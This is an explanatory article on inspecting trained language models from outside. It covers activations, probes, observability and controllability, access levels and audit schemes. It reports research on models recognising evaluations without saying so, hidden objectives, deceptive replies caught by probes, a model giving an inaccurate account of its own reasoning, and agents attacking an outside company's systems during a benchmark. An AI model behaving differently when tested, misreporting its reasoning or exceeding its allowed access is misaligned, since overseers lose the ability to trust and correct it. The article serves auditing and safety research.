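# Inspecting a Trained AI Model from Outside: Observing, Controlling and Describing Its Internal States

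## What a trained model contains and who might inspect it

In an outside inspection, a person or organisation that did not build a trained AI model examines it. An inspector can ask the model questions and read the answers, as any customer can. With more access, an inspector can also study the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Research on what those numbers mean is called interpretability.

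The models discussed here are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. The developer, meaning the company or group that trains the model, sets up a large network of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure alters those numbers until the network predicts text well. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line. Alex Mallen of the safety organisation Redwood Research says in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, "You're sort of growing it." Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its models do most of what they do.

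### From a prompt to an answer

A short prompt can illustrate what a trained model contains. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The model continued with "Austin".

The text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common short words are usually one token each, but longer words may be split. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which may become "com", "put" and "ation". The Dallas prompt is about ten tokens long. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers.

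Every layer performs two operations. An attention step moves information between positions in the text, so that the position of the final "is" can draw on "capital" and "Dallas". A feed-forward step then processes each position separately. Both add their results to the list already there, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses in an equation that amounts to this:

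h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + F(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the running total at one position after layer ℓ, a list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. A(ℓ) and F(ℓ) are the contributions of the attention step and the feed-forward step. The model's activations, or internal states, are the numbers in the residual stream and the other intermediate values inside the layers. Even a modest model produces many of them. Gaperon, the open model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position. Ten tokens would produce about 1.3 million numbers, counting only the residual stream after each layer.

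After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the vocabulary held just two tokens, with scores of 5 and 3, their probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12. The surrounding software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

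Many models write out a passage of reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. It consists of sampled tokens like any other output, and the answer can draw on it. Reading the chain of thought can be revealing. Axios reports that OpenAI agents attacked an outside company's systems in July 2026 while trying to solve a coding benchmark, and that investigators found the exploit described as "outside intended scope" in one agent's reasoning.

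Much of what an inspector can do depends on distinguishing a model's weights from its activations. The weights are the numbers fixed by training. They determine what each layer does to its input, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The activations are numbers specific to a single input. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt changes the activations from that word onward, and the answer becomes "Sacramento".

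### Why good behaviour leaves its cause open

A model can reach a correct answer in more than one way. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 and got 95. When they asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Their analysis of the activations pointed instead to two pathways whose results combined to give 95. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Checking only the answers would not distinguish this model from one that carries the 1, and the model's own account would have misled anyone who relied on it.

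The difference hardly matters in arithmetic, but it matters a good deal if a model behaves well because good behaviour earns a high score. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), which describes researchers' search for an objective that colleagues had trained into a model, compares the problem to *King Lear*. Lear's daughters understand that he is judging them, and two of them tell him what he wants to hear. An AI system could likewise be "right for the wrong reasons", and could behave differently once those reasons no longer favoured good behaviour.

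For that, a model would need some way to tell a test from ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers usually measure it by having a second model search the chain of thought for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation". Figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggest that this method can miss many cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's comparison of two successive Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model mentioned testing unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone reading only the chain of thought would have concluded that awareness was declining.

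The figures do not prove that Opus 4.6 noticed the tests as they happened, since the question itself may have prompted the recognition. It is also unclear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour. In some of the studies that Donnelly and colleagues review, strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of a test changed its safety-relevant behaviour, but the direction of the change varied between models. Another study added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models and found small effects at most. Still, doubt alone led an outside evaluator to decline to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment, in a case cited by Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its results unreliable.

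### Recording, changing and describing internal states

If a model's behaviour doesn't show what caused it, the next step is to look inside the model. An inspector wants to record the internal states, change them, and describe in words what they mean.

Recording activations is the easy part of inspecting a model, because anyone who has the weights and the exact input can run the model again and save every activation. The obstacles are practical, such as the volume of data and the need for the whole input, including any instructions a company placed before the user's text.

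The weights also make it possible to change an activation in the middle of a run. Bucknall and Trager list this as a separate form of access, since an arrangement that lets a researcher view a model's internals need not let the researcher alter them. The Dallas prompt shows what alteration adds. Lindsey and colleagues had found activity corresponding to "Texas" between the question and the answer. They suppressed it and put in its place the "California" activity that they had recorded on the Oakland prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. That is much better evidence of an intermediate "Texas" step than the mere presence of the pattern, which might have played no part in the answer. (Control engineers have stricter notions of what it takes to observe or control a system's state, and neither saving all the numbers nor overwriting some of them automatically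 satisfies those.)

An inspector can have a complete record of a model's computation and still be able to explain very little of it, because current methods fall short at putting internal states into words. The usual unit of description is the feature, a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 5". Researchers find candidate features automatically and then label them, typically by reading the passages on which each is most active. The label is an interpretation and can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues worked with 30 million features and still reported satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they wrote, they had captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

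It is sometimes easier to look for one chosen property in a model's activations. Researchers do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect that property. Heidari and colleagues built probes for evaluation awareness from 16 pairs of prompts, with a real user announced in one prompt of each pair and an AI evaluator in the other. The average difference between the two prompts' activations gives a direction, and the probe scores any new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

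The standard measure of such a detector is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In all six open models that Heidari and colleagues studied, the AUROC at the best layer exceeded 0.7, so given one benchmark prompt and one ordinary user's prompt, the probe put them in the right order more than seven times in ten. A judging model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to benchmark prompts. The probe may be responding to differences in style and subject between benchmark prompts and ordinary conversations, so these results don't establish that the models recognized the tests without saying so.

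Donnelly and colleagues tried to remove that ambiguity. They trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tested whether probes and other tools for reading activations could predict the symbol, and none did so reliably.

### Three depths of access

How much of this an inspector can attempt depends on the access the developer gives. Researchers distinguish three levels of access, each of which includes the one before.

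| Access | What the inspector has | What it yields on the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | The word "Austin" |
| Grey-box | Some further signals, such as output probabilities or logs | How probable "Austin" was, and which tokens came next |
| White-box | Activations, gradients or weights | The "Texas" step, and the chance to replace it |

Gradients, in the last row, measure how much a result would shift if one nudged each number inside the model slightly.

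Papers differ on what grey-box access, the middle level, includes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count the chain of thought as grey-box information, along with sampling probabilities and some activation patterns. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) allows the chain of thought to come with black-box access and extends grey-box access to fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the inspector chooses. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), written for accident investigations, uses the term for a company that runs someone else's model and holds its logs, prompts and records of actions, but cannot see its internals. Readers therefore learn little from an evaluator's report of "grey-box access" unless it lists the signals that were available. Training data, source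 code and internal documents fall outside this scale, and Brundage and colleagues call access to them "outside-the-box" access.

### Who the inspectors are

The people with the deepest access work for the developer. Axios reports that every leading AI company now has a team whose job is to figure out what its models are doing. Such a team can read the weights, the training data and the code, and can ask the colleagues who built the model. The team's weakness is that its employer wants to release the product. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early, and compare this to the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had come to certify 96% of that aircraft's parts itself before two crashes killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of staff reported undue pressure from management.

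A neutral third party is an inspector outside the developer with no stake in the result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's conditions for evaluators, including that they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI safety. A critic of that movement may not accept such an evaluator as neutral, even if it holds no equity.

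Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have no product to sell. They have tested Anthropic and OpenAI models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed. Brundage and colleagues note that government agencies struggle to match private salaries, which makes it hard to keep specialists. METR is the best-known non-profit evaluator. In October 2026 it began work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and it will publish its risk assessments. Outsiders had seen far less before then. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely, if ever, received access to model internals.

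Commercial auditors, such as the consulting firm Accenture, which also evaluates for Anthropic, can bring staff and experience from other industries. But they depend on clients for their income, which may make them less objective. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audit work and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues count that arrangement among the causes of Andersen's impaired objectivity.

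Academic researchers choose their own questions and publish their methods, but they usually see a commercial model only through its inputs and outputs, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes. They get around this by studying models whose weights anyone can download, which gives them full white-box access without asking anyone's permission. Donnelly and colleagues, in Tübingen, used an open model from the Chinese Qwen family, and Heidari and colleagues, in Montreal, used six open models from four families. The largest model either group studied has 49 billion weights, and only someone with access to the leading companies' closed models can check whether the findings hold for those models too.

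## What it means to observe and control an internal state

Control engineers call a system "observable" or "controllable" only if it passes specific mathematical tests. Rudolf Kálmán introduced these tests around 1960 for linear systems, in which each new value is a weighted sum of earlier values and inputs. A system's state is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what the system does next. The state is observable if someone who knows the inputs and outputs over some period can work it out. It is controllable if suitable inputs can move it from any starting value to any other in a finite time.

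For a linear system that moves in steps, the equations are:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Here x is the state, u the input and y the output. The matrix A sets how the state changes by itself, B sets how the input affects it, and C sets what the sensor reads. If the state has n numbers, the system is observable exactly when the matrices C, CA, and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹, stacked vertically, have rank n. The readings then give n independent equations for the n unknowns. The system is controllable exactly when B, AB, and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, placed side by side, have rank n.

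### Two rooms and one sensor

Suppose two rooms are x1 and x2 degrees warmer than the outdoors. Every hour the first room keeps 90% of its extra warmth and the second keeps 50%, and neither affects the other. This gives A = diag(0.9, 0.5), a matrix with those two numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

If the only thermometer hangs in the first room, then C = (1, 0), and the readings are x1, 0.9x1, 0.81x1 and so on. The stacked rows, (1, 0) and (0.9, 0), have rank 1. The second room's temperature never affects the readings, so the observer can't recover x2, however long they wait.

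Now suppose the sensor reports the sum x1 + x2, and that it reads 3 at first and 1.9 an hour later:

x1 + x2 = 3

0.9x1 + 0.5x2 = 1.9

Subtracting half of the first equation from the second leaves 0.4x1 = 0.4, so x1 = 1 and x2 = 2. The rows are now (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5), which have rank 2. One sensor is enough here because the rooms cool at different rates. If both kept 90% of their warmth between readings, every reading would be 0.9 times the last, and nobody could work out x1 and x2 separately.

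The rank test gives only a yes or no answer, so a state that passes can still be hard to recover in practice. An error of 0.1 degrees in the second reading would shift the estimate of x1 by 0.25 degrees. If the second room kept 89% of its warmth instead of 50%, the same error would shift the estimate by 10 degrees.

The same two rooms illustrate control when a heater replaces the thermometer. A heater in the first room alone has B = (1, 0), and the second room loses half its warmth every hour whatever the operator does. A unit that heats or cools both rooms equally has B = (1, 1) and AB = (0.9, 0.5), and the matrix with these two columns has rank 2. Suppose both rooms start at the outdoor temperature and the operator wants x1 = 1 and x2 = 2. Cooling by 2.5 degrees puts both rooms at −2.5. An hour later they have drifted to −2.25 and −1.25, and heating by 3.25 degrees brings them to 1 and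 2.

### Which outputs a prompt can reach

To apply these definitions to language models, researchers first had to decide what the state is. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) define it as the context window, the most recent tokens that the model can take into account. They call this the "neural state", although it contains text and no activations. The choice is natural because a model that writes one token at a time has only the text so far to carry forward. But their theorems therefore concern which text a user can bring about, and do not directly concern the activations inside the layers.

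Under the first definition, a model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, there is an opening token from which the model will almost certainly produce that sentence within a fixed number of steps. Roughly, a sentence is meaningful if someone could assemble it from fragments found on the internet, which excludes gibberish. The second definition covers a simplified conversation in which the user and model alternate single tokens. The last ℓ tokens are controllable if, for any starting text and any choice of ℓ tokens, some finite sequence of user tokens makes the context window end in those ℓ tokens.

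The first of two theorems gives a necessary condition. For any newest ℓ − 2 tokens and any desired next token, some choice of the older tokens must make the model produce that next token. This is necessary because the model writes every second token, so the user can place a desired token in those positions only by getting the model to write it. The second theorem gives a much stronger condition, which is sufficient. It requires that trying each possible token at a certain position, with all others fixed, produces every possible next token exactly once.

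Ordinary models seem unlikely to meet that condition. Many words could probably replace "Fact" in the Dallas prompt without changing the answer "Austin". Soatto and colleagues therefore consider meanings instead of sentences, and define a meaning as a class of sentences that the model treats as equivalent. They postulate that a well-trained model maps meanings to meanings almost one to one. They call this the "most fragile element" of their analysis and say it cannot yet be tested. Their experiments examined whether models can judge sentences, and did not measure controllability. Their conclusion that a user can steer a chatbot to any meaning therefore depends on this postulate.

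Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, asked which outputs a prompt of at most k tokens can make a model produce when placed before a given text, a question that one can test directly. They call the set of these outputs the reachable output set. A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of texts, each paired with a target output, if the target lies outside the reachable set in at most a fraction ε of cases.

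They also proved a limit for a single attention layer. Let Y* be the output that the user wants from the layer at the positions of the fixed text. The fixed text alone produces some output at each position i, and part of it, P(i), is perpendicular to Y*. The prompt has to cancel that part. No prompt of k tokens can do so if, at any position,

‖P(i)‖ > k γ(i), where γ(i) = (e^α / g(i)) σ_v M_u and α = σ_q σ_key M_u M_x / √d_key

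The three σ terms are the largest factors by which the layer's value, query and key matrices can stretch a vector. M_u and M_x are the lengths of the longest token vectors in the prompt and in the fixed text, g(i) measures how strongly the fixed text attends to itself, and d_key is the size of the key vectors. For example, if γ is 0.2 and the perpendicular part has length 1.5, the theorem rules out every prompt of up to seven tokens, because 7 × 0.2 is less than 1.5, but it does not rule out prompts of eight tokens. The theorem does not extend to a full model, which stacks many such layers with other operations between them.

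The accompanying experiments used Falcon and Llama models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. Bhargava and colleagues took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prompts that would make the model rank the actual next token first. Prompts of up to ten tokens succeeded more than 97% of the time. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole range of likelihood, the success rate for Falcon-7b was only 46%, though a few prompt tokens were enough to make some of the least likely continuations the most likely. These figures are lower bounds, because a search can fail even when a suitable prompt exists.

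More recently, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, replaced the search for a single token with sampling over whole conversations. They pick a measurable property of the output, such as formality on a scale from 0 to 1, and divide the scale into N bins. The model is controllable on a set of values if every starting text can reach all of them. To find the bins reachable from one starting text, the tester needs at least this many sampled conversations:

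m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p))

Here δ is the accepted chance of missing a bin, and p is the probability below which the tester ignores a bin. With ten bins and δ and p both set to 0.05, the formula gives 104. It requires no assumptions about how the model works.

When users stated the level of formality they wanted, none of three small open models was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples in the request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Being able to reach a level of formality also doesn't mean a model will produce it when asked. Without examples, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random output.

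Cheng and colleagues stress that their guarantees hold only for the chosen prompts, starting texts and measure. This matters to an inspector worried about rare triggers. If only one prompt in a million brings out a behaviour, that frequency is below any practical value of p, and the method would treat the behaviour as unreachable.

### What outputs reveal

The main work on observability is *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2025). It grew out of *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024), whose title comes from a half-joking proposal to call unobservable state trajectories "feelings". The 2025 paper again treats the state as a window of c tokens. It distinguishes recovering the initial window from the outputs (observability) from recovering the current window (reconstructibility).

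Its first theorem assumes that the model picks each token by a fixed rule. After t steps, an observer who sees only the output can reconstruct the last t tokens of the state. After c steps, the observer can reconstruct the whole window, because it then consists entirely of tokens the observer has watched the model produce. The initial window is also observable if the observer can see the prompt.

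Another theorem shows that some models which feed a vector, instead of a chosen word, back into themselves are neither observable nor reconstructible. The proof constructs one whose visible output never changes, whatever its state. It doesn't show how common such models are, but any design that passes vectors from step to step loses the guarantee that the text contains the whole state.

Hidden instructions also break the guarantee in ordinary models. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 (released in 2019) and LLaMA-2-7B (2023) a one-token system prompt that the user could not see, and tried 100 different tokens. After 100 tokens of output, the largest group of hidden prompts that produced identical text still contained 35% of the candidates for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. In a test with 1,000 candidates on GPT-2, an optimised user prompt reduced the largest group to about 1%, but that prompt consisted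 of vectors, which nobody can type into a chat window. These percentages cannot be applied to current models, but any inspector who works through a product with undisclosed instructions still faces the same obstacle.

None of this recovers activations from text. Liu and colleagues treat activations as separate from the state and note that infinitely many activations lead to the same next word. Someone who knows the full text still needs the model's weights to work out which activations occurred.

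The classical definitions fit more closely when a model has a built-in memory. Mamba models, for example, carry a hidden state of fixed size from token to token. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) applies both concepts to them and distinguishes reaching any hidden state from reaching any output. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes variants whose designers structured the matrices to guarantee that the state is controllable and observable, and reports that this also improved training efficiency. However, the simple rank tests assume fixed matrices, and Mamba adjusts some of its matrices to the input.

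### Recovering a state and understanding it

With white-box access, an inspector can record a model's activations directly instead of inferring them from outputs. The inspector can also change the activations, for instance by adding a chosen vector, which is called steering. Prompts give much less precise control because they are made of discrete tokens, so they can reach only isolated points in the continuous space of possible activations. Under the strict engineering definition, activations are therefore not controllable through prompts alone, although a prompt may bring them close enough to a target for practical purposes.

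Activations also determine the input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same activations at the last token. The proof assumes smooth components, randomly chosen initial weights and a finite number of ordinary training steps. Because the model is a smooth function of its weights, the weights that give two particular prompts the same activations form a set of measure zero. Random initial weights have zero probability of being in that set, and training does not move them into it. In about five billion comparisons, no two prompts produced the same activations in any of the models tested.

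The same researchers built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from one layer's activations, provided they are recorded at every position. It goes through the positions in order, trying candidate tokens at each one until a token reproduces the activations recorded there. In a test on GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts. Each prompt was 20 tokens long and took 28 seconds on average. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a follow-up, treats efficient computation as the remaining difficulty, since only one prompt could have produced each set of activations.

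But an inspector who recovers a prompt in this way has learned nothing about what the model did with it. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that when a probe fails to find something about the input, the activations still contain that information. However, if the activations preserve the whole prompt, they also preserve many properties of it that the model never uses. A powerful enough classifier can find these too, so finding a property this way is weak evidence about how the model reached its answer.

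### When a description is adequate

In the two-room example, anyone who recovers x2 = 2 also knows what the 2 means, because an engineer chose x2 to represent the warmth of a room. A trained model's activations have no such labels. Inspection therefore needs a third property besides observability and controllability, which we can call articulation, meaning that a state can be described correctly and usefully in words.

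A workable criterion is that a description of an internal state is adequate if it correctly predicts the model's behaviour, both on new inputs and when someone changes that state. There is no rank test for whether a description is adequate.

The description "the model first identifies the state as Texas, then finds its capital" predicts the model's answer to the Oakland prompt. It also predicts how the answer to the Dallas prompt changed when Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the California activity. A weaker description, "this pattern is active when the text concerns Texas", could be perfectly accurate on new text and still give no reason to expect the swap to change the answer.

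New inputs alone may not show which account of a model's method is right. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's own account, it adds 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method, carrying a 1 from the last digits. In the account researchers drew from its activations, one pathway estimates the sum roughly and another computes the last digit. Both accounts predict correct answers to other sums, but their predictions differ if someone suppresses the activity that computes the last digit. If the two-pathway account is right, the rough estimate remains and the answer should stay near 92. If the schoolbook account is right, the tens digit could also be wrong, because it depends on the carried 1.

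The criterion is stricter than requiring a description to preserve information. Natural language autoencoders, for instance, turn an activation into text and rebuild the activation from that text, but a good reconstruction does not guarantee that a reader could predict from the text what the model will do. More than one explanation can meet the criterion, since rival explanations can make the same predictions on every test anyone has run. A description can also work for short factual questions and fail on long conversations, so the inspector has to state the range of inputs and interventions over which it held.

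Correct predictions count for little if they would have been easy without the description. Suppose a person who sees only the prompts correctly predicts the model's behaviour on 90 out of 100 new prompts. If adding the description raises the score to 92, the description has contributed very little, even though 92% is a high score. In the fairest comparison, the prompt alone suggests the wrong prediction, and the inspector writes down each prediction before running the model.

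## Choosing how much access the question requires

How much access an inspector needs depends on the claim under test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that should keep a required accuracy when noise disturbs its images. An inspector can check this by adding noise to test images and counting the errors, without looking inside the model. The same idea underlies Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wants developers to state their safety claims and embedded evaluators to verify or falsify them. (Embedded evaluators are outside inspectors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's.)

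Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications. A regulator might ask whether the model approves men and women at different rates, whether it lies to applicants about why it refused them, and whether it has a hidden objective.

The approval rates are a matter of outputs alone. A common measure is the demographic parity gap:

Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here f(x) is 1 if the model approves application x and 0 if it refuses, A is the applicant's group, and E is the average. If the model approves 62% of men and 55% of women, the gap is 0.07. If an inspector tests 50 applications from each group, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.1, larger than the gap. With 5,000 from each group, the standard error falls to about 0.01. The inspector needs more applications, and access to activations would add little.

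A false statement may be an honest mistake, so to show that the model lies, an inspector has to compare the model's statements with its beliefs. Asking the same question in a neutral setting can sometimes reveal those beliefs, but only if the inspector can guess which statements to check and the model answers honestly in that setting. The model's activations are another source of evidence.

A hidden objective is the hardest to rule out, because the claim that a model has none covers every situation, including those the model treats as unobserved. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows the question to whether a model ever tries to subvert its developer's control. Answering even that requires four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests find no tendency towards it, that the model has never attempted it while in use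 inside the company, and that the developer can detect subversive reasoning. Part of the evidence is in training records and company logs, so even complete access to the finished model would not be enough.

### What each kind of access adds

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the general case for inspecting more than a model's outputs. At the time, outside inspections of leading models relied mainly on queries. They argue that a query can prove that a failure exists, but that without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that there are none. The techniques they catalogue, together with later proposals, can be roughly ordered by how much access they require. The order isn't strict, because a developer can, for instance, allow fine-tuning without revealing any activations.

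An inspector who can see only outputs looks for failures by trying different inputs. The outputs come from the whole product, so after a refusal the inspector may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the reply.

Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, reduce the need for sampling. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in a thousand tries on average, 1,000 samples will miss it 37% of the time. With log-probabilities, an evaluator can get the 0.001 probability from a single run.

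The raw chain of thought can show whether a model failed a test because it couldn't do the task or because it chose not to. An inspector who can also edit the text can, for example, delete a remark about being tested and see whether the remark affected what the model did next.

Activations may contain information that never appears in the model's output. Casper and colleagues illustrate their value with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. If no classifier could determine from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be strong evidence that the model doesn't pander to political views. But an inspector would rarely get this result, because activations almost always preserve the whole prompt, including details that the model doesn't use.

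Gradients speed up the search for inputs that cause failures. If an inspector wants to know how to change the 4,096 numbers that represent one token so that a refusal becomes less likely, nudging each number in turn would take more than 4,000 runs. One gradient computation gives the effect of each nudge. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks use gradients indirectly. Some estimate them from large numbers of queries, and others use gradients to attack an open model and then try the result on the closed one.

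A steerable endpoint is a remote connection for steering a model or suppressing parts of its activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers. It allows experiments like the swap of "Texas" for "California".

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If so few examples produce a dangerous ability, the model probably had it already.

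Casper and colleagues call a sufficiently flexible remote connection to a model "de facto white-box" access. In their catalogue, unrestricted white-box access, which gives the inspector the weights themselves, adds only the ability to copy the model. An inspector with a copy also no longer has to trust the developer's servers to return genuine results.

Training data can help explain where a behaviour came from. Casper and colleagues mention audits of widely used datasets that found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed. Earlier checkpoints, versions of the model saved during training, can show when a behaviour appeared. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,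 because the problem arose much earlier in development. Developers also use models internally long before release, when a misaligned model could already do harm.

### Access levels for the EU code and for company audits

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define which access is appropriate. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels that correspond to standards mentioned in the code:

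- Access Level 1 ("best practice") gives evaluators queries, the chain of thought, checkpoints, a version of the model without safety training, and the ability to switch off filters. They also receive basic information such as the system prompt. It might suit a minor update.
- Access Level 2 ("the state of the art") adds log-probabilities, control over sampling, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. It might suit a model with a significant jump in capabilities.
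- Access Level 3 ("more innovative") adds full activations and gradients, along with details of the training data and complete internal test reports. It might suit a case where the decision to release a model depends on the result.

All three access levels give evaluators at least 20 business days, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Now that METR works inside Anthropic, white-box access may soon no longer count as "more innovative".

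Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to a company as well as its models, and at higher levels auditors rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Access to models | Duration | What could still escape the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries, chain of thought, logits | Weeks to a few months | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment |
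| AAL-2 | Grey-box access to key systems | Months at least | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models | Several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Weights, training data and deployment settings, with tamper-evident logs | Continuous | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, an inspector might conclude that three weeks of testing revealed no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that such an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. AAL-2 might cost $1 million or more, and the two highest levels might cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately and thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

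They also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit's findings are correct for the model examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, the company may run a riskier model internally or change the filters around the audited one. Deeper access to the audited model would not help with either problem.

Both schemes rest mainly on expert judgment about which access is useful. Neither measures how much better an inspector performs with each additional kind.

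### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) made such a measurement in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They simulated inspectors with different amounts of three resources: access to the model, data (number of queries or transcripts) and compute (size of the probe that makes the inspector's judgment). For every combination, they trained probes on cases with known answers and scored them on new ones.

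Each probe first received the model's outputs, then the scores or probabilities behind them, then the hidden layers one at a time, from the output inward. The researchers ran every combination 64 times, using eight draws of the data and eight starting points for the probe. They then traced which combinations performed equally well, to see whether an inspector could make up for a lack of one resource with more of another. The probes' scores are lower bounds, since a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

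The first task was to estimate the demographic parity gap. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, rewarding or penalising the gap during training so that its size varied. The probe saw between 4 and 100 queries with the classifier's responses. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and using a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This small improvement is expected, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs.

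In the second task, a dishonest developer received a query and returned the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose that input to reverse the prediction while remaining hard to detect. With predictions alone, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however much data or compute the probe had. The raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the AUROC on average, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably retains details that later layers lose.

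Even with full access, the average AUROC was therefore only about 0.7. The simulated developer also passed on genuine activations from the wrong input. A developer who fabricated activations to match the query would be harder to catch, though inventing consistent activations across several layers is more difficult than changing one answer.

For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asked whether a statement was true, and a system prompt told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer that it otherwise got right. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the system prompt. With the largest probe, the average AUROC over the four models was:

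| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| The above and log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The above and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

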